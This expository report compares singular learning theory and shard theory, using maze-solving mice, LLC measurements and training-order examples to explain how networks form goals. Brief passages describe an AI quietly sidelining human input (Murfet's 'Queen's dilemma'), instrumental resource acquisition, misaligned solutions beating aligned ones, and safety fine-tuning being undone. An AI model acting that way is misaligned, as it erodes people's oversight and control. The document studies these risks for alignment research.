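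Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this trade-off to alignment. They suppose that the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is aligned, and that the designers have specified what they want perfectly, so that only the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. This is a more favourable case than the mouse whose training mazes always had cheese in the corner, because here the data count against the wrong solution. When n is large enough, the designers "get what [they] asked for", but below the crossing point the posterior still favours the misaligned solution.

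Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the aligned solution to be the complex one because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. They imagine designers who supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications. A network might satisfy nearly all of it with a much simpler rule of thumb, and would lose only a little accuracy by getting the rare cases wrong. On the numbers above, those rare cases also need the most data before they change which solution is favoured. They add that engineers often compress trained networks to run them on phones or robots, which could make the problem worse because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

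Other unwanted solutions might be hard to avoid because the pattern behind them appears throughout the data. Some sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so a network may learn them from many unrelated tasks. In Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", an AI has correctly learned that people make worse decisions than it does, and it might gradually sideline human input without ever openly contradicting anyone.

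To explain how designers might control such outcomes, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how training data affect a network's internal structure. Because the loss is an average over the data, patterns in the data determine the geometry of the loss landscape. That geometry affects how the network develops, including which solutions it passes through and in what order, and this development forms the internal structure that produces the network's behaviour. Methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences change the data, so they affect the internal structure only through these intermediate steps.

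There is evidence for parts of the chain. Deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and these are also the most stable. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take these as signs that some patterns in data are "deeper" than others. By contrast, they suspect that safety fine-tuning, which other researchers have easily undone, creates only shallow structures. These results show that data influence development, but they don't give a designer a way to work out which data would produce a desired value.

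Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to argue that AI engineers need a theory, even if trial and error has worked well enough so far. Tinkering was enough to build steam engines, but higher temperatures and pressures led to fatal accidents, and building safe engines came to require thermodynamics. The comparison is a reason to look for a theory, but it does not show that singular learning theory is the right one. They also concede that the amount of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

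A more basic limitation is that "aligned" and "misaligned" are labels for two regions of weights. The formula contains a loss, an LLC and a number of samples, but no term for a value or a goal. If the labels were swapped, the same arithmetic would favour a simple aligned solution over a complex misaligned one. Which label belongs to the simpler region is an empirical question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for their answer from general considerations about human values, without measuring the LLC of any network's values. A region's LLC also doesn't show whether a network in that region has one goal or a collection of shards. To find out, researchers still have to look inside the network or watch what it does in new situations.

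### Does a low LLC mean a simple solution?

The argument also depends on the LLC being a good measure of simplicity. Joar Skalse (2023) disputes this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, as part of a broader criticism that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should do very badly on further points, but a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on further images. The network could have fitted its training images with many useless functions, so it must have some bias towards the useful ones.

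Some introductions to singular learning theory appear to explain this bias. They explain that the posterior favours a low LLC, that a low LLC corresponds to a simple function, and that simple functions do well on new data. Skalse objects to the middle step. He describes a model with 15 weights,

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

which can represent any polynomial up to the fourth degree. The higher powers of x have more weights multiplied together, and he argues that this gives a complicated function more room than a simple one. A learner of this kind would be biased towards the wrong answers, although it satisfies all the theory's assumptions.

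In the comments, Murfet was not sure which functions in this model had the lower LLC. Counting the free directions supports his doubt, since x² and x⁴ both leave ten. But he agreed that one could build a model in which a low LLC went with a function that most people would call complicated. In his view, the LLC measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, and was never meant to capture simplicity in the abstract, such as the length of the shortest computer program for a function.

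Skalse argues more generally that a learner's bias comes from its prior and from the map between weights and functions, and that the theory abstracts away from both. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the LLC is calculated from that map. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Watanabe's theorems hold for such a wide range of maps that they cannot identify what is special about neural networks, but a particular network's LLC does depend on its map.

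Foré also pointed to a theorem about new data. For a Bayesian learner whose model can represent the truth, the expected error on a new sample is about λ/n, where λ here is the learning coefficient of the whole model and n is the number of training samples. With a coefficient of 100 and 10,000 samples, that is 0.01. The theorem covers generalisation only to new samples from the same source as the training data. It gives no assurance about an agent whose situation has changed, which is when its values matter most.

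Murfet separated two questions that he thought people had confused. The first is how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can do well on new data, which he thought singular learning theory came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in fact do this on the data people care about, and he conceded that the theory was far from answering it. Skalse said he could not have put his own criticism better. He also thought that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, but that the theorems do not show this, so anyone who relies on it is adding an assumption. At the time, Murfet thought the theory's main promise was in explaining phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

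### Whether counting would do as well

Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is that most random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, and that training is roughly like sampling at random from the settings that fit the data. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil develops a similar idea and asks what the theory adds to it.

Erdil treats the weights as having a finite number of possible settings, as they do in a computer. Some functions correspond to many more settings than others. He models SGD as a random process whose chance of ending at a given function is proportional to the number of settings that produce it, multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially as the loss rises. A simple function needs only some of the weights, so the others can vary freely and many settings produce it. This produces a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity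 without the geometry of singular points.

One commenter answered with a model that has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. If the correct output is always 0, the model is perfect whenever a or b is 0. On a graph of the two weights, these perfect settings form two lines that cross at the origin. They all give the same function, so counting the settings for each function cannot favour one point on the lines over another. Singular learning theory favours the crossing point because there are more nearly perfect settings around it. Erdil replied that counting on a suitable grid would show the same crowding, and that he saw no reason to care which weights a network had if the function was the same. The commenter suggested that the choice of weights could matter when training stops a little short of a perfect solution, since the network then computes a nearby function instead.

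The two approaches differ more clearly on the effect of the amount of data. If each function has a fixed number of settings, a simple function's advantage stays the same however many samples there are. In singular learning theory, the advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, because more data narrow the range of settings that count as nearly perfect. For two solutions with equal loss and LLCs that differ by 20, going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples adds 46 to the log-odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC.

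Erdil accepted that his version leaves out what happens as the data and the resolution increase, but he doubted that this reveals much about real networks. He argued that if smoothly varying weights were essential, networks should have become worse at generalising as engineers moved to less precise arithmetic, and he did not think they had. He also used his account to calculate the best learning rate for a large language model, but the answer was far from actual practice, which suggested to him that the account was missing something important.

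### Finite data and noisy training

The free energy formula describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that this limit is a poor guide to real networks, which have very many weights. With finite data, the formula's error could be very large, and in the worst case, guaranteeing its prediction requires a number of samples exponential in some power of the number of weights.

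He also points out that exact singularities are fragile. Suppose a model has one weight w and outputs w², and the correct output is 0. With squared error, the loss is w⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. If the correct output is 0.001 instead, the loss becomes (w² − 0.001)², which has two ordinary minima with an LLC of 1/2. Any shift in the correct output, however small, has the same effect on the LLC. Real data and real networks are full of such small mismatches, so Vaintrob expects few of the singularities in a tidy mathematical model to survive in the real loss.

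The single-weight example also suggests why the theory might work better than this implies. The two losses differ noticeably only at tolerances of around a millionth or less, so a learner with far fewer than a million samples would behave as though the LLC were still 1/4. Vaintrob agrees that approximations often work better in practice than in the worst case, but he gives two examples where he thinks this approximation fails even for Bayesian learning.

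In one example, a network learns to add numbers on a clock face. A different theory, taken from physics, treats the network's units as independent draws from a common distribution and correctly predicts the outcome. The leading complexity term in that theory comes from the large number of units, not from a singularity, and it is not a rational number, as an LLC has to be. In the other example, a large table of weights is replaced by the product of two smaller ones. The formula works if each component of the table is either exactly zero or clearly larger than zero. In tables from trained networks, the components shrink gradually, and Vaintrob finds that the formula then gets even the free energy's growth rate wrong. He admits that he has left out much of the mathematics and that his link from this example to real training is only a rough guess.

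Vaintrob still admires much of the experimental work done under the theory's name. Researchers can measure how the loss responds to small disturbances whether or not there is an exact singularity nearby, and he thinks these measurements are useful for understanding learning. He would rather describe them in the language of physics than as confirmations of Watanabe's formula. Murfet took a similar position on AXRP. He said that the unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent phase transitions, and that only experiments could settle whether they do. He and his colleagues had found such transitions in toy systems, but he thought it unclear how relevant these were to very large models.

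Noise in training may be another reason to expect similar behaviour without exact singularities. SGD computes each step from a small batch of data, so its steps contain an error that depends mainly on the learning rate and the batch size. Once the remaining differences in loss between parameter settings are smaller than this noise, they no longer guide training, and a nearly flat region has much the same effect as an exactly flat one. The volume of settings with similar loss around a solution could then influence the outcome long before training reaches a minimum.

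Lau and colleagues found a pattern that fits this idea when they trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on small photographs with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries over part of each previous step) led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though most runs ended with a training loss close to zero. The optimiser therefore affects which solution a network reaches among several that fit the training data about equally well, but the posterior in the free energy formula has no term for the optimiser. According to *Math for AI safety*, whether the geometry can predict what gradient descent selects is still "a central open question".

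## One maze task explained by both theories

Researchers from both programmes have studied agents that learn to find cheese in a maze, usually with the cheese in or near one corner. The shard theorists examined the inside of a trained network to find what determined its behaviour. The singular learning theorists measured how the complexity of networks changed during training. The tasks differ somewhat, but they are similar enough to compare how each theory explains why an agent heads for the corner.

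### A mouse with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralization. Turner supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million weights and sees the maze as a small colour picture. At each step, it moves a mouse in one of four directions or keeps it in place. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and reaching it brought a reward of 10.

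Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. These mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner often overlap at first, then separate at what the researchers call the decision square. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the familiar block, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these and carried on towards the top right in most of the rest.

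Three distances helped predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. A statistical model that used only these distances was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", a reduction in errors of more than a third. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it from the model lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

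A mouse that only wanted to eat soon would care about the number of steps and ignore the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing nearby cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it, as shard theory would suggest, although they are more confident about the effect of steps than that of straight-line distance. They also treat the fact that the choice is predictable as evidence that the mouse has several goals that depend on context. But a mouse that scored every square by a single rule, with points for cheese, closeness to the corner and a short walk, would be just as predictable. The statistics show that the mouse's choice depends on the maze, but not whether separate influences produce it.

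The network was one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues trained with progressively larger blocks where cheese could appear, from one square wide to fifteen. The networks with the two smallest blocks never went after cheese outside the top-right area. In the other thirteen, cheese far from the corner was always less attractive, even when the training block had covered more than a third of the grid. Straight-line distance from the decision square had a less consistent effect, which had the expected sign in nine of the thirteen, was zero in three, and was reversed in one.

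The network with a one-square block is hard to explain with the simplest version of shard theory. In training, the cheese was always in the corner, so reward should have strengthened the pull of both equally, as it did in the mouse with two weights. But only the corner came to affect where the network went. As with the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line, reward alone can't explain the preference.

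### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, its internal activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found eleven that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive values appear at the grid position corresponding to the cheese's location, and they move when the cheese moves.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. So the channels affect the mouse mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

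A second test, on 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. It measured how much the mouse's action probabilities changed, averaged over every open square, when the eleven channels' values were replaced with values from other mazes. The change was 1.26% when those mazes had cheese at random positions and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place as in the original maze. Swapping eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by about 0.6% in either case. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% should have been larger if the original eleven channels carried only the cheese's position.

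They also edited the channels directly. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, tried every open square as a target, and calculated the typical probability that the mouse gave to each step of the direct path there. On 13-by-13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they had not found.

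Another experiment altered the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues recorded its activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a similar "corner vector" by opening a path further into the top-right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, which surprised the researchers. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

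This is the study's best evidence for separable influences, because the researchers could weaken one tendency while strengthening the other. But the result may reflect what the mouse sees more than what it wants. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a mouse that can't see the cheese won't go to it, however much it wants cheese. In shard theory's terms, the eleven channels could belong to the world model that shards use, since even a network with only one goal would need to know where the cheese was.

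*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the group's earlier web write-up, made the stronger claim that the channels were a "motivational API", meaning a set of controls that an outsider can use to change what the agent pursues. It also acknowledged that the mouse was harder to steer to some places, and that the group had picked its opening animation to look good.

When a reader asked how the project related to shard theory, Turner listed the claims he had in mind:

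- Agents have several goals, which different contexts activate.
- One can predict which goal will be active from the past rewards that resemble the present situation, for example by asking whether the cheese is near the top-right corner.
- Each goal is made of smaller parts, or subshards, that researchers can manipulate separately. Channels 55 and 42, for instance, had different effects when the group edited them.
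- It is more useful to think of an agent in this way than as an optimiser of one fixed objective.
- One can predict which goals an agent will form from its schedule of rewards, and researchers should practise doing so on current systems.

Turner thought that the group had looked for shards and found them. The experiments support some of these claims better than others. The mouse's choices do depend on context, and different channels have different effects. The claim about how goals form matters most for designers, but studying a finished network can hardly test it. The closest evidence comes from the fifteen training blocks, where a wider block generally produced a mouse that would look for cheese beyond the corner. Turner said that he would not have attempted the project without shard theory, though he had not yet worked out how much credit the theory deserved for its success.

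### Regret in place of loss

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues approach a similar mouse from the other direction. Most of them work at Timaeus, a research organisation that Hoogland directs. They first had to adapt the free energy formula, because Bayesian learning needs to know how probable each weight setting makes the data, and a reward is not a probability. They borrowed a rule from control theory that makes an outcome's probability proportional to e^(−cost), and took an episode's regret as its cost. After n episodes this gives

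posterior probability of w ∝ exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w),

where φ(w) is the prior and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret of a policy with weights w. (The estimate reweights the episodes, since policies with other weights may have produced them.) The free energy of a region is then

F ≈ nG + λ log n.

G is the regret of the policy at the centre of the region, and λ is its LLC, now calculated from regret instead of loss. As before, a simple policy S can beat a complex policy C with lower regret until the number of episodes reaches n*, where

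n* / log n* = (λ_C − λ_S) / (G_S − G_C).

The theorem behind this formula requires that no episode earn more than the best average return available from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic maze if the network can represent a perfect policy, but it can fail in an environment where outcomes are partly random. Policies that are only locally optimal, such as heading for the corner when the cheese may be elsewhere, must also satisfy a further condition, which researchers have to check case by case.

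The scale of the rewards also matters, which has no counterpart in ordinary prediction. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged but doubles all the regrets, so n*/log n* is halved. The formula therefore does not give an absolute number of episodes at which a real agent should change its policy. It is more useful for predicting the direction of the change. With more experience, the favoured policy should have less regret and, typically, a higher LLC.

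### From wandering to finding the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested this prediction in a 13 by 13 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves an open square of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse can start in any cell. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and is placed at random with probability α. If the mouse reaches the cheese at step T, the return is γ^(T−1), so a quick route earns slightly more than a slow one. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly at any point in training. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, to train a network with fifteen convolutional layers.

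The mice did not improve evenly. They stayed with one kind of behaviour for a long time and then changed to another fairly quickly. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the typical sequence had three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Success when cheese position is random | Mean LLC (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (phase 1) | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 8% | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
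| Corner-seeking (phase 2b) | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 29% | 126.2 ± 47.0 |
| Cheese-seeking (phase 3) | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 100% | 328.7 ± 85.2 |

The LLC figures come from Elliott and colleagues, who trained 25 networks from different random seeds. The success rates come from counting cells. Of the 120 cells where the cheese could be, a wandering mouse passes through an average of ten further cells before it reaches the corner. A corner-seeking mouse finds any cheese that is neither below it nor to its right.

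At each change of phase, regret fell sharply while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the run they show in detail, stopping training after about 2,000 updates would have left a mouse that was good at reaching the corner but missed much of the cheese. The mouse went through all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. Elliott and colleagues had chosen these values of α and γ because they gave the largest share of runs with both phase changes.

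A statistical test rejected a straight-line relationship between the three phases' average LLC and their average regret (p ≈ 0.0001). This suggests that the LLC is not just regret measured in another way, since that would produce a straight line. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, so it does not explain the staircase either.

During the cheese-seeking phase, the LLC gradually declined in every run, although the mouse's behaviour and regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This agrees with the rule that the posterior favours the lower LLC when regret is equal.

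They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. A corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse both perform perfectly on those episodes, so they can't be distinguished by behaviour or regret. The LLC still often showed a spike or a change of slope when the mouse went from one phase to the other. These estimates were much noisier than the main ones, but they raise the possibility of detecting a change of goal without testing the mouse in situations where its behaviour would reveal the change.

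### When the mouse changed

Elliott and colleagues repeated the experiment with α between 0.4 and 0.7 and γ between 0.97 and 0.99. The closer γ was to 1, the longer the mouse wandered before it became a corner-seeker. If a mouse starts five rows and five columns from the corner where the cheese is, a direct route takes 10 moves. Wandering takes about 12.5 on average, because the mouse wastes moves once it is against a wall. With γ = 0.98, the return is about 0.83 for the direct route and 0.79 for wandering. With γ very close to 1, the two returns are almost equal, so the mouse gains little from taking the direct route.

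All the mice with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped the corner-seeking phase and went directly from wandering to cheese-seeking, as did some with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7.

For runs that did include the corner-seeking phase, a simple equation fitted the number of updates before it began, with errors of at most about 9%:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15 / (1 − γ).

This gives about 990 updates for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The γ term has the sign expected from the free energy formula, since a smaller advantage should take longer to matter. The α term is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues point out that more randomly placed cheese gives the mouse more incentive to stop wandering, so the change should come earlier if the LLCs stay the same, but it came later.

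A further problem is that an ideal learner with the estimated LLCs would jump straight from wandering to cheese-seeking and never favour corner-seeking. The rules of the grid imply that going from wandering to corner-seeking adds about 0.14 to the average return when α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and that going on to cheese-seeking adds about 0.37. The mean LLC rises by 98 at the first change and by 203 at the second. Dividing the rise in LLC by the gain in return gives n*/log n*, which is about 700 for the first change and under 600 for the second.

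This calculation is rough, because the LLC estimates vary widely between runs and the formula leaves out smaller terms. Still, it suggests that the experiment supports the theory less than the two staircases seem to. The theory correctly predicted that regret would fall as complexity rose, but it does not yet explain why these mice spent so long going to the corner. The reason may be how SGD moves through the weights.

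### How often the cheese must be elsewhere

Elliott's grid simplifies a task that Abdel Sadek and colleagues had used, in which the maze has inner walls and the cheese is in the top-left corner in most training mazes. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the corner until around 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it off the dish in 1% of the mazes was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish. In a harder task with keys and chests, the figure was again around 10%. The share of revealing examples that an agent needs evidently depends a lot on the task.

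The share matters in both theories. In singular learning theory, a smaller share moves the crossing point to a larger number of episodes. In shard theory, a maze with the cheese elsewhere lets reward strengthen cheese-seeking without also strengthening corner-seeking. But neither theory predicted 10% for one task and 1% for another.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse for much longer in the dish task, but it became only slightly more robust. This is mild evidence against a simple reading of the formula, in which only the amount of data matters and longer training should make up for a small share. However, the formula doesn't specify how much longer the training would need to be.

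Changing the mix of mazes during training was more effective. When an adversary chose mazes where the mouse's regret was high, every version of the method prevented the wrong goal in the corner task at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most capable adversary, which had access to the best possible return in each maze, prevented the wrong goal at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. It did so by keeping the rare mazes, making similar ones through small edits, and training the mouse on them repeatedly. A poor estimate of regret can undo the advantage. In the keys-and-chests task, an adversary that estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training, because the agent had seldom done well in the mazes that mattered.

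### A habit or a simple policy

Both theories lead us to expect that a mouse will go through a corner-seeking stage if the cheese is often in the corner, and both trace this stage to the training distribution. A shard theorist would say that a beginner's moves up and left come before reward more often than its moves down and right, so they gain strength. A singular learning theorist would say that "up or left, whatever you see" is a very simple policy because it does not use the picture. These explanations are compatible, since the rewards make up and left better than down and right, while simplicity helps explain why the mouse starts with a rule that ignores its surroundings.

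Shards are supposed to be active in some contexts and not in others. The wandering phase does not look much like this, but the corner-seeking phase looks more like it. In the corner-seeking phase, the cheese affects the mouse's route only when it lies between the mouse and the corner. Otherwise, the mouse heads for the corner.

The two theories differ on what happens to corner-seeking later. In shard theory, it is a habit that reward has strengthened, and it may persist beside a newer habit of seeking cheese. This fits the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, which still went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others after 200 million training steps. In singular learning theory, corner-seeking is a simple policy that a more complex one displaces once there is enough data. This fits Elliott's mice, which ended up taking the shortest path to the cheese wherever it was.

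These results don't conflict, because the mice had different training data. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right block during training, so a mouse that preferred that region missed almost no reward, and more data of the same kind would not have removed the preference. In Elliott's grid, with α = 0.6, a corner-seeking mouse missed the cheese in about 42% of episodes. Shard theorists can say that so many missed rewards let cheese-seeking become stronger than the older habit, while singular learning theorists can say that Langosco's mazes did not favour a policy of seeking cheese everywhere.

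Elliott and colleagues draw a related contrast, without mentioning shard theory. On what they call the standard view, a trained policy is a refined and extended version of earlier policies, and a bad policy late in training is a sign of poor optimisation or too little computing power. On their view, later policies can differ in kind from earlier ones, because a phase transition can replace the underlying algorithm, and a bad policy may persist because it is simpler. The first part of the standard view is consistent with shard theory's example of a baby that builds a planner out of its reflexes and keeps those reflexes.

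To look for a remaining habit, one could remove the cheese once a mouse has reached the cheese-seeking phase and see where it goes. If it steadily drifted to the top left, that would suggest that the corner habit had survived under a stronger one. The test would not be decisive, since the mouse has never seen a grid without cheese and might go up and left for some other reason.

### Gradual strengthening and sudden change

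Shard theory describes values that grow through many small reinforcements, whereas singular learning theory emphasises sudden transitions. A reader raised this difference in the comments on *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a LessWrong post about the LLC. The reader's impression was that a useful part of a network can strengthen continuously during training, so there may be no definite moment when it appears. The reader asked why, in that case, we should expect dangerous capabilities to arrive suddenly.

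Hoogland replied that he did not expect all of them to. Sudden ones are more dangerous because nobody can see them coming, so they are a good place to start. He called it an open question whether continuous strengthening contradicts the idea of phase transitions or supports it. Part of a network can grow steadily stronger without its effect on the whole network's behavior growing steadily too.

The mouse with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the corner weight stays at 5 while the cheese weight grows at a constant rate from 0 to 10. Whenever the corner and the cheese are in opposite directions, the mouse chooses the cheese with probability σ(cheese weight − 5). To reach the cheese, it must make that choice ten times in a row. It succeeds about once in a thousand attempts when the cheese weight is 5, 28% of the time at 7, and 83% at 9. An observer who recorded only the successes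 would see almost no successes in the first half of training and then a rapid increase, although the weight grew at the same rate throughout.

A sudden fall in regret is therefore compatible with shard theory. The jump in the LLC is better evidence for singular learning theory, because shard theory makes no predictions about the geometry of the regret landscape. But the jump doesn't rule out gradual growth inside the network, since researchers estimate the LLC from changes in regret near the current weights.

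The maze experiments also show signs of more gradual change. A few of Elliott's mice went through a further phase in which they had learned to reach cheese on one side of them but not yet on the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested fully trained mice in a single maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Mice trained on a larger share of mazes with cheese elsewhere succeeded in more of these positions. This compares separately trained mice, so it does not show how any one of them learned.

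An apparent jump in training can also consist of several steps. Hoogland and his colleagues studied when small language models learn to continue a sequence they have seen earlier in the text, and found that what had looked like a single change happened in two steps. In the first step, the model began to form components that look back at the previous word, the loss changed only slightly, and complexity fell. In the second, the rest of the circuit formed, the loss fell, and complexity rose.

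Mini and colleagues examined the inside of trained networks, while Elliott and colleagues tracked the behaviour and overall LLC of networks during training. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating the LLC separately for each layer, which might reveal structure that does not yet affect the policy. Nobody has yet combined the methods of the two studies by also tracking the cheese channels during training, which could show whether those channels grow steadily before the mouse starts to seek cheese or appear only when its regret falls.

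## Whether the order of training matters

An ideal Bayesian learner that receives a fixed set of independent samples reaches the same posterior whatever their order, because it multiplies its prior by the probability of each sample, and the order of multiplication does not affect the result. But shard theorists expect early rewards to affect what an agent learns later, as when liking juice leads a baby to seek out more of it. If twin mice train on the same mazes in opposite orders, the Bayesian argument implies that they should end up alike, while shard theory allows them to differ.

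The disagreement is weaker than this suggests. Pope denies that deep learning depends much on order, and singular learning theorists accept that SGD is not an ideal Bayesian learner. How much order matters in practice depends largely on whether later training determines everything that earlier training influenced.

### Two lessons in either order

A network with two weights, invented for this report, is enough to show that the order of training can matter. For the input (x₁, x₂), the network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0. Lesson A has the input (1, 0) and lesson B has the input (1, 1). Both lessons have the target 1, and the loss on each is half the squared error. Gradient descent on lesson A can change only w₁, because x₂ is 0. On lesson B it changes both weights by the same amount.

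Suppose the network trains on one lesson until its answer is correct, and then trains on the other. If A comes first, w₁ rises to 1. The network then already gives 1 + 0 = 1 on lesson B, so B changes nothing and the weights stay at (1, 0). If B comes first, both weights rise to 0.5. Lesson A then raises w₁ to 1, which leaves the weights at (1, 0.5). The network now gives 1.5 on B instead of 1, so learning A has undone part of what it learned from B.

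Only (1, 0) is right on both lessons. If the second network is trained further on a mixture of both lessons, it moves to (1, 0), and the effect of the order disappears. A Bayesian learner with plenty of samples from both lessons would also settle at (1, 0).

It is different if the last stage of training contains only lesson B. Any two weights that add up to 1 are then right. Because B always changes both weights equally, it never changes the difference between them, and the outcome depends on where the stage began:

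| Weights before the last stage | Weights after it | Output on lesson B | Output on lesson A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 |

All three networks are perfect on B, and more training on B would not change them, but they still differ on A. The difference between the two weights still reflects each network's training history because lesson B does not constrain it. For the same reason, the two-weight mouse never lost the head start on its corner weight.

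Singular learning theory is largely about such free directions. With lesson B alone, the loss contains a single square, so the LLC is 1/2 and the perfect solutions form a line. Lesson A adds a second square, which raises the LLC to 1 and leaves only one solution. The theory can therefore be used to measure how much freedom the data leave, and the effects of training history can persist within that freedom. It can't be used to predict where on the line a network will end up, because every point there has the same loss and the same LLC, and the free energy formula doesn't distinguish between them. The outcome depends on the prior for a Bayesian learner and on the starting point for gradient descent. A Bayesian learner trained on lesson A in an earlier stage would also still take those samples into account, whereas gradient descent retains only whatever effect remains in the weights.

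The effect of training history can fade even along a free direction. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the difference between the two weights would halve about every 700 steps, and all three networks would drift towards roughly (0.5, 0.5). Noise in SGD may have a similar effect when some of the equally good solutions are simpler than others, as the slow fall in the LLC of Elliott's cheese-seeking mice suggests.

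### How large the difference is after one step

For a single small training step on each of two sources, Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general formula for the effect of the order:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Here θ_AB is the weights after training on lesson A and then B, and η is the learning rate. The gradient of lesson A's loss at the starting weights is g_A, and H_A is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights, which slightly changes the second lesson's gradient. The formula takes the difference between this change in one order and in the other.

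The order of training matters when one lesson changes the gradient of another. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, one step on A and then one on B gives (0.19, 0.09), while the reverse order gives (0.19, 0.10). The second weight differs by 0.01, which is η². If the inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither lesson would have affected the other's gradient, so the order would have made no difference.

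Sweeney tested the formula on four language models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, using pairs of sources such as code and news. When two models were trained in opposite orders, the direction of the difference between them showed which order each was trained in in 66 of 72 cases. With only one of the two models available, the method did no better than chance for three of the four language models. The trace of training order also faded quickly when pairs of models were trained further on identical batches from a third source. In the runs where the trace started in the predicted direction, typically 27% of it remained after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen.

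This measures the difference between the models in only one direction, and the difference in other directions may have lasted longer. Most of the experiments also used a few steps of plain SGD. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of recent gradients, which give recent lessons another way to affect the next step. For AdamW, the unmodified formula predicted only weakly, at best, which order would do better.

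### From the posterior to SGD

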